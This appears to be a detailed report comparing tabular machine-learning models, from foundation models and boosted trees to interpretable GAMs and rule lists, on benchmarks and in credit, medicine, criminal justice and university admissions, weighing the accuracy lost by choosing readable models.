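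Handling larger tables required changes in model design. The second version of TabPFN treats every cell as a separate item and compares the cells within each column with one another, so the computation for each column grows with the square of the number of rows. TabICL, on which TabICLv2 is based, summarises each column, compresses each row into a single list of numbers, and then compares only those lists across rows. TabPFN-3 accepts up to a million rows.

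Progress since then has been quick. TabPFN-3, the best single model on the leaderboard in June, was twelfth of 99 entries in October. RealMLP, the best conventional network, was 21st and LightGBM was 25th. By 16 November 2026, according to the Neuralk-AI team, the official leaderboard had 109 entries and was led by two foundation models, LimiX-2 (Elo 1998) and Kumo-Tabular (1971). The team's own model, Seldon, was fourth with 1904, but its 95% confidence interval overlapped those of the three models above it, so the order of the top four is uncertain. The top models' lead over tree-based models is much clearer. On the October ratings, LightGBM would win only about 4% of comparisons with LimiX-2.

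Companies that sell foundation models produced most of these reports, and some of TabArena's maintainers work at Prior Labs. But the leading entries come from Prior Labs' competitors, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

### Large tables, new groups and later dates

TabArena splits its rows at random, so the test rows come from the same source as the training rows. This suits an investigator looking for fraud among last year's transactions, who can train a model on a random part of them and search the rest. But a bank that wants to block fraud as it happens needs a model trained on past transactions that works on future ones, and a random split would make such a model look better than it is.

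*Beyond IID* (2026), by Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes the second kind of problem. (IID means independent and identically distributed, the usual assumption behind random splits.) Its 142 datasets, selected from 1,128, have between 100 and a million training rows. Some have a temporal split, in which all the test rows are later than the training rows. Others have a grouped split, in which the test rows come from hospitals, countries or customers not in the training data.

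The first results, from June 2026, covered 11 models, three of them foundation models. The foundation models were significantly better than all the others on half of the datasets, and at least one matched the best of the others on a further 20%. The conventional models did better on the remaining 42 datasets. Many of these had temporal splits, hundreds of columns or categories with many values, but such datasets also tend to be large. Of the temporal datasets, 57% had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the rest. When all the properties were analysed together, only having more than 100,000 training rows and having grouped splits significantly hurt the foundation models' rank.

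Newer foundation models have narrowed this gap without closing it. Prior Labs ranks TabPFN-3.5 first on BeyondArena overall but finds tuned conventional networks still ahead on grouped, temporal and large data. When large tables are excluded, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of these networks on grouped and temporal data. *OrionMoE-v1.0* (2026) also ranks a conventional network, RealMLP, first on both kinds of shifted data, with scores of 1220 on grouped splits and 1325 on temporal ones. Hand was right that shifting populations upset the ranking, but simple models did not take the top places.

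Rankings on grouped data also depend on whether the models see the column that identifies the group. Purucker and colleagues normally delete this column when each row has its own outcome. When they left it in, the order of the models changed a lot, and one version of TabPFN improved substantially. Prior Labs gave its own models this column in its comparison, which differs from BeyondArena's procedure.

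Very noisy data may be another weak point. Developers commonly discard artificial tables whose outcome can't be predicted from the columns, and *TabAbax* warns that this filter removes the kind of weak-signal table that many real problems resemble. A high rating also doesn't guarantee success on a simple pattern. The Neuralk-AI team extended the earlier two-input problem to eight inputs, with the outcome depending on whether an odd number of them are on. They then flipped 5% of the outcomes, and the best possible accuracy was 95.4%. Seldon reached it, but Kumo-Tabular, which ranks above Seldon on both leaderboards, got 67.4%.

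*TabAbax* includes BeyondArena's October ratings for 41 entries. On this scale, unlike TabArena's, default XGBoost has 1000 points. The entries for the forest, the linear model, RealMLP and LightGBM are tuned and ensembled unless marked otherwise.

| Model | Elo, all 142 datasets | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Improvability, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1429 | 1405 | 1498 | 7.8% |
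| TabPFN-3 | 1233 | 1233 | 1236 | 14.6% |
| RealMLP | 1225 | 1206 | 1274 | 15.5% |
| LightGBM | 1150 | 1143 | 1170 | 17.4% |
| Random forest | 951 | 962 | 924 | 23.5% |
| Linear model | 908 | 949 | 793 | 29.0% |
| Random forest, default | 873 | 889 | 830 | 26.1% |

The leading models are closer in error than one might expect from their ratings. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) compares each model's error on BeyondArena with that of a tuned conventional network and takes the median over datasets. The median reduction in error is 6.0% for Kumo-Tabular, 1.7% for RealMLP, and 1.3% for LightGBM with extra preparation of the columns. On a typical dataset, choosing between a good conventional network and good boosted trees therefore makes little difference.

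### The ordering, place by place

Some deep networks now deserve first place on tabular data. Pretrained networks lead clearly when rows are split at random. Networks trained from scratch lead boosted trees by a modest margin, and only after tuning and ensembling. On TabArena's June ratings, LightGBM would still beat RealMLP in 39% of comparisons. With default settings, boosted trees lead the networks trained from scratch; in September, CatBoost had 1355 points and RealMLP had 1217. Erickson and colleagues call the contest between trees and networks a false dichotomy because a mixture of both beat either kind alone.

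The two kinds of **ensembles** rank far apart. Boosted trees come second, as in the conventional ordering, but the tuned and ensembled random forest trails all three boosting programs by more than 200 points on TabArena and more than 160 on BeyondArena. On TabArena the random forest, a black box, also scores 101 points below the EBM, which is made of readable curves. The EBM, which the conventional ordering leaves out, would rank between boosted trees and random forests by accuracy.

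The third class, **support vector machines**, is missing from both BeyondArena and TabArena's initial list, and its place is much less certain. The 2014 comparison put the best of them level with random forests and ahead of boosting, but boosting programs have changed since then. xRFM, a newer method that also predicts by measuring the similarity between cases, offers indirect evidence. It had 1350 points on TabArena in June, close to XGBoost and above both the EBM and the random forest. This shows what the general approach can do on current benchmarks, but a standard support vector machine could score differently. At most, the evidence places support vector machines near random forests, which only loosely supports ranking them third.

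**Single decision trees** are on neither leaderboard. In Breiman's ten comparisons the forest always made fewer errors, which remains good evidence that a tree grown by CART ranks below ensembles. The comparisons don't show whether trees rank above linear models, where the picture places them, and the two toy problems showed that either can outperform the other by a wide margin.

**Linear models** are last in TabArena's June table, 38 points below even an untuned random forest. On BeyondArena, a tuned linear model beats the untuned forest. In classification it nearly ties with the tuned forest, with an expected win rate of 48%, and it falls far behind only in regression. Its results also vary more, since it can be the best choice for a table or a terrible one, and a forest is seldom either. In classification, its average gap to the best method is larger than the tuned forest's (31.0% against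 27.6%), yet it finishes near the top more often.

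## How often does an interpretable model match the best black box?

TabArena's Elo ratings indicate how often an EBM should beat the leading black boxes, but not how much accuracy a user loses by choosing an interpretable model. Several groups have tried to measure that loss directly by running interpretable models and black boxes on the same tabular datasets. Their findings range from no strict tradeoff to a black-box win on two datasets out of three. Much of the disagreement comes from which models each group called interpretable, which black boxes it ran and how large a loss it treated as negligible.

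### Additive models against the usual black boxes

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024; journal version 2026) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common models on 20 tabular datasets. The common models were linear or logistic regression, decision trees, and five black boxes: random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost and two neural networks. Half the datasets were for classification and half for regression, according to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026). Kruschel and colleagues tuned every model, which took 68,500 training runs, or about 245 per model and dataset. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data.

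That conclusion is safe but weak, because one matching dataset is enough to support it. It leaves out the share of datasets on which a GAM matched the best black box and how far GAMs fell short on the others. The number of runs makes each score more reliable, but the sample is still 20 datasets.

An earlier, smaller study by five of the same six researchers shows the gaps on individual datasets. In *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*, Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) compared five GAM-type models, a linear model and a decision tree, mostly at default settings, with four black boxes: a random forest, two gradient-boosting programs and a neural network, also mostly at default settings. They split each of 12 datasets into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and averaged the results over all five choices of test part.

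The table gives the best score in each group. For regression, the score is the square root of the mean squared error, so lower is better. For classification, it is the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect F1 score is 1. The last column compares the errors of the best model in each group, using 1 minus F1 as the error for classification.

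| Dataset | Rows | Measure | Best interpretable | Best black box | Interpretable model's error, relative to the black box's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices | 205 | error | 0.083 | 0.093 | −11% |
| Student grades | 649 | error | 0.730 | 0.712 | +3% |
| Violent crimes | 1,994 | error | 0.311 | 0.319 | −3% |
| Water safety | 3,276 | F1 | 0.634 | 0.646 | +3% |
| Stroke | 5,110 | F1 | 0.928 | 0.930 | +3% |
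| Telephone customers leaving | 7,043 | F1 | 0.800 | 0.790 | −5% |
| Credit (FICO) | 10,459 | F1 | 0.728 | 0.722 | −2% |
| Bicycle rentals | 17,379 | error | 0.060 | 0.041 | +46% |
| California house prices | 20,640 | error | 0.181 | 0.163 | +11% |
| Income | 32,561 | F1 | 0.866 | 0.868 | +2% |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | F1 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0% |
| Airline satisfaction | 103,904 | F1 | 0.951 | 0.963 | +32% |

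Interpretable models did at least as well as the best black box on five of the 12 datasets, and had at most 5% more error on nine, including those five. On the other three, the best interpretable model had 11% to 46% more error. Zschech and colleagues call the differences "marginally small", since the largest are 0.012 in F1 and 0.019 in regression error. But 0.019 is nearly half of the black box's error on the bicycle data, which is 0.041.

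The airline and bank results depend on counting ExNN as interpretable. ExNN is the best-scoring interpretable model on both datasets, but it is a network that mixes all the inputs before it fits any curves, and Zschech and colleagues themselves find its output hardly interpretable when there are many inputs. Without ExNN, the tie on the bank data becomes a small loss. On the airline data, the best interpretable model is then a single decision tree, with 0.950. The best true GAM, the EBM, has 0.945, which means 49% more error than XGBoost.

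The black boxes may also have been weaker than they could have been. The random forest did worse than the single tree on six of the 12 datasets, whereas Breiman's forests beat his trees on all ten of his. Its settings were probably poor, and on the three smallest datasets it was the best black box available. The stroke result is also hard to interpret because seven of the 11 models have exactly the same F1, 0.928. Such a high score for a rare outcome suggests that the researchers averaged F1 over both classes, in which case a model that never predicts a stroke would do almost as well as the others.

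Picking the best model in each group after seeing the scores also favours the larger group. The comparison had seven interpretable models and four black boxes. If all 11 had been equally good, an interpretable model would have come first by chance about 64% of the time.

### Models with at most seven parts

The most quoted figure is much more favourable to simple models. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a study in which researchers at the business school INSEAD and Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp compared "white box" and black-box models on nearly 100 classification datasets. For almost 70% of the datasets, according to the article, a white-box model could be used without losing accuracy. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023), a summary for managers, repeats the figure.

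The study's results were nearly the reverse. By F1 score, the best black box beat the best white box on 62 of 90 datasets (69%), and the best white box matched or beat it on the other 28 (31%). The two versions would be compatible if the article counted small losses as no loss, because the researchers found that the gap was small on most datasets. But the article states no such tolerance, and the study counted any lead as a win. The 70% figure should therefore not be read as the share of datasets on which a simple model does at least as well.

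The study also defined white boxes very strictly, allowing only decision trees, sets of if-then rules and logistic regressions with at most seven leaves, rules or coefficients. The limit comes from cognitive load theory, which INSEAD Knowledge summarises as the claim that people can comprehend only about seven rules or nodes. The sleep apnea card shown earlier, with five rows, would qualify, but a GAM with a curve for each of 13 inputs would not, and the study included no GAMs. It therefore measures how much accuracy is lost by using a very short model. The black boxes were random forests, non-linear support vector machines, neural networks with one inner layer, and any tree, rule set or regression with more than 50 parts. Boosted trees were absent, so the study tested neither the strongest white-box models nor the strongest black-box models.

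The researchers chose the best model in each group by its score on the test rows, which here favors the black boxes because they had three to six candidates and the interpretable models had only three. If all the models were equally good, a black box would come first on between half and two-thirds of the datasets, not far below the observed 69%. The black boxes' advantage is still real. In a test based on average ranks, which doesn't involve picking winners, each of the three standard black boxes was significantly better than each of the three interpretable models.

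Sorting the datasets by the relative difference in F1 produced an S-shaped curve. The difference was small for most datasets, very large for a few, and strongly in favour of the white box for a few others, so an average would describe the pattern badly. A hospital that picks a seven-part model will probably lose little but may lose a great deal, so it has to find out which kind of dataset it has.

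The researchers then trained the small models on the best black box's predictions instead of the real outcomes. These models were slightly more accurate on average than small models trained directly on the outcomes, though the gain was clear only on the datasets where a black box had been ahead. The gain may arise because the black box's predictions leave out some of the noise in the original outcomes. Some of the measured loss in accuracy therefore came from how the small models had been trained rather than from their size, which fits the earlier comparison between greedy and optimal trees.

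### Which interpretable model stands for the rest?

The number of interpretable model types a study needs to try depends on the task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, by Billa and colleagues, covers nine methods on 137 real-world regression datasets and seven on 79 real-world yes-or-no classification datasets. Some methods, such as the EBM, are in both groups. The study includes no black boxes, so it does not measure the gap between them and interpretable models.

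In regression, the EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data, consistently outperformed linear models and single trees. Properties of a dataset, such as how linear its relationships are, also predicted fairly well which method would win. In classification, the ranking was not stable, and the same properties did not reliably predict the winner. An analyst with a regression problem can try an EBM and symbolic regression and be fairly confident that other readable models won't do better. An analyst with a classification problem needs to try more kinds of readable model.

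The table from the 2022 study shows the same contrast on a small scale. The EBM was the best interpretable model on all five regression datasets. On the seven classification datasets, the best interpretable models included spline GAMs, the EBM, ExNN and GAMI-Net, a GAM that learns its curves with small neural networks.

Billa and colleagues removed artificial datasets because many follow exact formulas that favour certain methods and differ greatly from typical applications. The 90 datasets in the Goethals study come from the same archive, the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, but include simulated ones. Some of the very large gaps may therefore come from noiseless rules like the nine-input problem discussed earlier, on which a seven-leaf tree cannot do well.

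### When "no significant difference" means very little

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) is the largest collection of results. It covers 143 published papers that tested both a generalised additive model (GAM) and a neural network on the same data, with 430 datasets in total. The original researchers judged the neural network better on 27% of the datasets, the GAM better on 19%, and the two equivalent on 9%. They gave no clear verdict on the rest, often because they were mainly interested in a third model.

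Doohan and colleagues then analysed the reported scores and found no significant overall difference in any of the three most common measures. They conclude that neither class is consistently superior. But the estimates are compatible with large differences in either direction, so they can't establish that the two classes perform equally, or even similarly. For regression error, the central estimate is 12% higher for the GAM than for the network, and its standard error implies a 95% range from 36% lower to 93% higher.

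The estimate also describes an unusual case. Doohan and colleagues took the overall difference from the model's intercept, which applies to its baseline categories: an engineering or computing paper from 2011, with at most 350 rows, at most five inputs, and a network with at most six adjustable numbers outside its input layer. Small networks were common in these papers. Among datasets with a reported network size, the median network had 21 such numbers, whereas the modest network described at the start of this report has more than 4,000. The review therefore mostly compares GAMs with networks too small to be used in a benchmark today.

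The 430 datasets are also not independent pieces of evidence. In the analysis of AUC, 97% of the variation that the model left unexplained was between papers, and 3% was between datasets within the same paper. The results depended far more on who ran the comparison and on what kind of problem than on which of a paper's datasets was used.

Even a perfectly run comparison can miss a real difference in accuracy if the dataset is small. The median dataset in the review has 1,400 rows. Suppose an analyst holds out 280 of them for testing, and the black box really is two percentage points more accurate than the interpretable model. If the two models disagree on 10% of the test cases, or 28, the black box should be right on about 17 of these and the interpretable model on about 11, a difference of six. Chance typically moves that difference by about five in either direction, so a standard significance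 test would detect the gap less than one time in five. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 2,000 test cases.

In the 2022 study, the best black box was ahead by 0.018 on the student grades, but the EBM's error varied between the five test parts with a standard deviation of 0.139. On the airline data, the lead was smaller, at 0.012, but the scores varied by just 0.002. The ties on the small datasets could therefore hide a real difference in either direction, and the clearest evidence of a gap comes from the large datasets.

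### The best black box keeps getting better

None of the studies above included a tabular foundation model, the kind that now leads the benchmarks, so an interpretable model that matched the best black box of 2022 may not match the best one of 2026. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares one such model, TabPFN, with XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. TabPFN's average score is 0.854 and XGBoost's is 0.828, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.010 to 0.047. *TabTune* (2025), which introduces a software library for tabular foundation models, puts their usual advantage over boosted trees at two to four percentage points of accuracy. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, by mindfulmodeler, reports that foundation models come first on about 83% of the 189 classification tasks in TabBench V2, although the benchmark's publisher, Neuralk-AI, also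 develops such a model.

The six-model comparison by Jia and colleagues mentioned earlier ran all three kinds of model on the same data. The average ranks by absolute error were 1.63 for TabPFN, 2.26 for the EBM, 3.30 for XGBoost, 4.33 for linear regression and 4.78 for a single tree. Because the EBM ranked ahead of XGBoost, the comparison would have counted as evidence that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy if it had left out TabPFN. TabPFN's lead over the EBM shows some loss of accuracy, though average ranks don't measure how much.

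These results are the best evidence for a consistent loss of accuracy on tabular data. If a good GAM roughly equals boosted trees on a typical classification task, it would trail the best foundation model by about two to four points. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from different sets of data, and those averages may hide the same S-shaped pattern as before, with many small differences and a few huge ones.

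Researchers have also improved GAMs. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a new spline-based GAM on the 300 datasets of TALENT, another public benchmark. Without any tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 models in regression and 7th of 32 in both binary and multi-class classification, though on average it was only just ahead of a plain neural network. The result shows that a sum of curves and pair terms can rank near the top of a large benchmark. It is weaker evidence about readable models, because this GAM includes a term for every pair of inputs, and as inputs are added there are soon too many terms to read.

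### Where the large gaps are

In the 2022 study, all three large gaps are on datasets with more than 17,000 rows. The earlier analysis of estimation error predicts a pattern like this. Doohan and colleagues also found that networks had done better relative to GAMs on larger datasets, measured by AUC, though this advantage had shrunk over the years. But size alone doesn't explain the gaps, because the income and bank datasets are larger than the bicycle and housing ones and have gaps close to zero.

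Noise and the shape of the boundary between classes also matter. In the Goethals study, the black boxes' lead was larger on datasets where a straight boundary separated the two classes badly, and smaller where more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome. The second finding agrees with Rudin's argument that simple models do well on noisy problems. It also fits the airline data, where XGBoost's F1 of 0.963 implies little noise, and the FICO credit data, where no model exceeded 0.728 and a GAM came first.

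The third factor is how strongly the inputs interact. In the bicycle data, where the effect of the hour depends on the type of day, errors fall as the models become more flexible: 0.499 for linear regression, 0.182 for a spline GAM without pair terms, 0.080 for a single tree, 0.060 for the EBM, which had ten pair terms, and 0.041 for XGBoost. The EBM's error was 46% higher than XGBoost's but 88% lower than linear regression's. An analyst who treated linear regression as the only interpretable option would have measured a loss relative to XGBoost 24 times as large as the EBM's. On the crime data, linear regression scored 0.312, the EBM 0.311 and the best black box 0.319, so more flexible models had no advantage.

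All of these gaps were measured on test rows that resemble the training rows. Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested models on rows that don't. They searched each of 40 regression datasets for a connected region where predictions would fail, held that region out of training, and tested their GAM and LightGBM on it. They then excluded datasets on which both models failed or both did very well. On 18 of the remaining 22, the GAM's *R²*, the share of variation it explains, dropped less than LightGBM's. The average advantage was 0.25, but two datasets account for much of that, and the median was 0.12. A smaller drop doesn't mean that the GAM ended up more accurate, and few users will encounter regions chosen to be this difficult. Still, a black box may lose some of its accuracy advantage on unfamiliar cases.

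## What happened in credit, medicine, criminal justice and admissions?

Benchmarks test models on datasets that have already been prepared. Lenders, hospitals, courts and universities also have to choose and check the data, and their mistakes harm some people more than others. So for each field it matters how much less accurate an interpretable model was, and who would have been harmed by the difference.

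### Credit: a tie on one dataset, a gap on another

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO published a set of loan records and invited researchers to compete at predicting default. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. The records describe homeowners who applied for a credit line of $5,000 to $150,000. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), which uses the same data, reports 10,459 cases and 23 inputs. The outcome to predict is whether the borrower fell 90 days behind on payments within two years, and about half did.

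FICO announced winners from IBM, Duke University and New York University. The IBM team, which came first, ignored the black box and submitted two rules with three conditions each. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) report in *AI Explainability 360* that the rules classified 72% of applicants correctly, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. A lender using the rules would make roughly 200 more mistakes per 10,000 applications, either refusing loans to people who would have repaid them or granting loans to people who would not.

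The judging favoured short models. Data scientists who knew the field saw each entry's explanations without its predictions and had to work out what the model had predicted. Their success rate counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%. On this description, the model's own accuracy did not enter the score, so the two points of accuracy that IBM's team lost did not count against it. Its first place shows that people could follow its rules quickly.

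The Duke team, which won a separate recognition award, gave up no measurable accuracy. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-layer additive model, closely related to the GAM. The first layer divides each input into brackets and assigns points. One input is an external risk estimate, for which higher is better. An applicant gets 0.782 points for an estimate below 64, another 0.748 for being below 71, 0.595 for being below 76 and 0.768 for being below 81, and loses 1.094 for having an estimate on file. An estimate of 73 adds 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 0.269 points, and an estimate of 33 adds 1.799. Training rules out negative points for the brackets, so a better estimate can never raise the predicted risk. The model then groups the inputs into ten themes, such as late payments or length of credit history, turns each theme's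 points into a probability of default, and combines the ten probabilities into one.

Chen and colleagues compared this model with many others, training most of them both on the raw columns and on the brackets.

| Model | Accuracy, bracketed inputs | Accuracy, raw inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | – |
| Single-layer additive model (a GAM) | 73.6% | – |
| XGBoost | 73.2% | 70.9% |
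| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Neural network, two layers | 73.1% | 68.4% |
| Support vector machine, non-linear | 72.7% | 69.7% |
| Single tree (CART) | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 67.9% |

The brackets improved XGBoost by 2.3 points and logistic regression by 3.2, while less than one point separates the top five models. XGBoost learns its own cut-offs, so it shouldn't need the brackets. Its gain suggests that it was overfitting the raw columns and that better settings might have helped. The random forest did worse than a single tree, which also suggests poor settings. The tie is still credible, because six of seven kinds of model also scored within two points of each other in Rudin and colleagues' separate comparison on these records.

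*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the Duke team's first paper on its entry, attributes such ties in accuracy to the inputs, since each of the 23 columns already means something to a lender.

*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a much larger lending study, found a gap between logistic regression and XGBoost. Zhao and Cochran did the study for FinRegLab, a US nonprofit, with funding from JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. They started from 750,266 new credit accounts, most of them held by people with good credit, and predicted serious default within a year. With credit bureau data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.865 and XGBoost 0.883.

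Zhao and Cochran worked out what a difference of 0.018 would mean for a cautious lender that accepts everyone with a predicted risk below 3%. Logistic regression would approve 65.2% of applicants. XGBoost would approve 2.5 percentage points more, but at least 9% fewer of the people who went on to default. Across the United States, they estimate, that would mean about two million additional credit cards and 152,000 additional mortgages a year. Using the simpler model therefore harms both the creditworthy applicants it rejects and the lenders, who make more bad loans. For lenders that accept riskier customers, the extra approvals shrank or disappeared, but XGBoost screened out even more of the defaulters.

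The study did not include a GAM, so it shows how much accuracy is lost by using logistic regression, not by requiring an interpretable model. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) suggests that a stronger interpretable model could close at least part of the gap. Schwartz and colleagues trained XGBoost on the full set of inputs for loans from the platform Lending Club, used SHAP to pick the ten most important inputs, and trained an EBM and an extended logistic regression on those ten. Both interpretable models performed comparably to XGBoost, which had almost nine times as many inputs. Whether the same would happen on FinRegLab's data is an open question. The answer matters financially to banks, since machine learning could cut the capital a bank must hold by 12.4% to 17%, according to estimates the paper cites.

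Readable models also help applicants, because US lenders must give anyone they reject the principal reasons. A lender using an additive model can read these reasons off the points. Post-hoc reasons can be confusing. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with messages from a credit agency, in which the same customer might get praise for using little credit and a warning about having fewer than five accounts, with no way to tell whether opening another account would help.

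### Medicine: the asthma pattern

The best-known medical case began in the mid-1990s, when US researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a rule-based model trained on the same records learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

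The pattern was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that relied on the pattern to send asthmatic patients home would have taken away the treatment that produced it. The researchers could not tell what else the network had learned, so they chose logistic regression and accepted the large loss in AUC.

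Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using data on 14,199 patients with 46 inputs. Their GAM with pairwise terms had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma effect appeared as a term in the model, where a doctor could see and remove it. Similar effects, which probably had the same cause, appeared for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Twenty years earlier, choosing a readable model over the black box had lowered AUC by 0.09. The 2015 GAM had no such loss relative to the tree ensembles, though the comparison did not include a neural network.

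Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 clinical studies in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*. A review of many studies is better evidence of what is typical in medicine than a single dataset. The reviewers sorted the studies' 282 comparisons between the two methods by risk of bias. A comparison could be at high risk if, for instance, the validation was unsound or the two models had received different inputs.

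The apparent advantage of machine learning in these studies came entirely from the comparisons at high risk of bias. In those 137 comparisons, its AUC was higher by an average of 0.34 on the log-odds scale, which would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference was zero.

The review's title is slightly stronger than its results support. The 95% interval around the zero difference runs from −0.18 to 0.18, so where logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, the average machine-learning model could have an AUC from about 0.71 to 0.78. FinRegLab's gap would fit easily inside that range. The median study had only 1,250 patients, too few for a flexible model to show much of an advantage. The review also counted single decision trees as machine learning, so it does not cleanly compare readable models with black boxes.

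### Criminal justice: a secret score and a public rule

Courts in the United States use a commercial tool called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin compares it with a short list of rules:

- Predict an arrest within two years for a man aged 18 to 20.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences.
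- Otherwise, predict an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences.
- Predict no arrest for everyone else.

An algorithm called CORELS found this list of rules in under a minute by searching for the best balance of accuracy and brevity. Rudin reports that, on records from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reports a similar comparison for the same county. COMPAS made correct predictions for about 65% of defendants. Logistic regression with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was correct for about 67%, and a non-linear support vector machine with seven inputs for about 65%. About 45% of the defendants reoffended within two years, so predicting that no one would reoffend would be correct for about 55%.

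These very different models most likely perform about equally well because the records leave out most of what determines whether someone is arrested again. The missing information limits a complicated model as much as a simple one. Given the earlier argument about noise, we would expect a tie here, and we can learn little from it about problems with more informative data.

COMPAS is also a poor example of a complicated black box. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The case shows that courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy. Two other studies that Rudin cites provide better evidence on complexity. They found that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted many types of reoffending about equally well.

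The secrecy of COMPAS harms defendants. Its survey covers more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of surveys contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A defendant who can't see the calculation will struggle to find the mistake. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

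Outsiders also have trouble criticising COMPAS accurately. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Publishing the formula would show what it uses.

The rule list, by contrast, is easy to object to because anyone can see that it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with a clean record, but not for every woman of that age. RiskSLIM produced a less blunt alternative, a scoring system for the risk of arrest within three years of release. It adds a point for being 18 to 24 on release and up to three for past arrests, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. A total of 0 means a 27% risk, 1 means 50% and 4 means 95%. Because the points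 are visible, a judge with information that isn't in the records can see roughly how much weight to give that information.

### Admissions: 136 graduates

Danish universities rank most applicants by their average grade in secondary school and let others apply for an assessment by staff. Between 25% and 30% of students drop out. When the government decided to cut university places by about 10%, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, asked which students the universities should have turned away. They trained models on 376,802 students who enrolled between 2006 and 2016, and tested them on 47,404 who enrolled in 2017.

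Each method then rejected the lowest-ranked tenth of the students in every programme, 4,025 people in all. These students had in fact been admitted, so the researchers could count how many of them went on to graduate, with a lower count indicating a better method.

| Ranking method | AUC | Future graduates turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Current rankings (grades or staff) | – | 2,281 |
| Logistic regression | 0.685 | 1,904 |
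| Boosted trees | 0.685 | 1,890 |
| LSTM (an older sequence network) | 0.674 | 1,863 |
| Transformer | 0.696 | 1,768 |

Logistic regression yields 377 more graduates a year than the current rankings, and the transformer yields 513 more. Choosing logistic regression, the readable model, keeps nearly three quarters of the transformer's gain but means 136 fewer graduates a year. Nielsen and colleagues value each extra graduate at about $230,000 in tax revenue, so the loss comes to $31 million a year, not counting the loss to the 136 people who would have earned a degree. The $31 million figure assumes, among other things, that rejected students don't graduate from a different programme.

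The transformer's advantage seems to have required both detailed data and an architecture that could use it. It was given each student's full record, including every course and the level and type of every exam, while logistic regression was given only averages and other summaries. Boosted trees had the same AUC as logistic regression when given the same summaries, so complexity alone added almost nothing. The LSTM was also given the full records and had a lower AUC, although it was somewhat better at identifying the weakest tenth. A readable model with better summaries might recover some of the transformer's advantage, but the study did not include one.

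The EU's AI Act classifies admissions systems as high-risk and requires transparency and human oversight. Nielsen and colleagues believe logistic regression could meet these requirements but are unsure whether a transformer could, because the available methods for explaining transformers can give inconsistent results.

Oversight costs money even when the model is readable. Nielsen and colleagues assume that officials would override 18% of the algorithm's decisions, a rate taken from a study of judges in bail cases, and use the old rankings instead. That would cost $15.6 million a year, about half of what the transformer adds. Because places are limited, an override that moves one applicant up also moves another down.

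Ranking applicants by average grade is the least accurate method in this study, and the easiest for any applicant to understand. The Danish case looks like the conventional picture, since accuracy rises and interpretability falls from grades to logistic regression to the transformer. But replacing the grade ranking with logistic regression, which is still fairly easy to interpret, saves far more graduates than replacing logistic regression with a transformer.

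### Does a readable model improve the final system?

All of these comparisons hold the data fixed, so they do not test Rudin's argument that a readable model ends up more accurate because it helps analysts find and fix faults in the data. Rudin's main example is the New York power-grid project, but no second team worked on it with a black box, so nobody knows how much of the improvement depended on readable models.

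The pneumonia case supports the first part of this argument very well. People found a dangerous pattern because they could read a model. Removing the asthma term would improve decisions about which patients to send home, but it would not have raised the measured accuracy. Asthmatic patients died less often in both the training and test data, so a model without the term should score slightly worse. An AUC computed from these past records doesn't measure the improvement in decisions.

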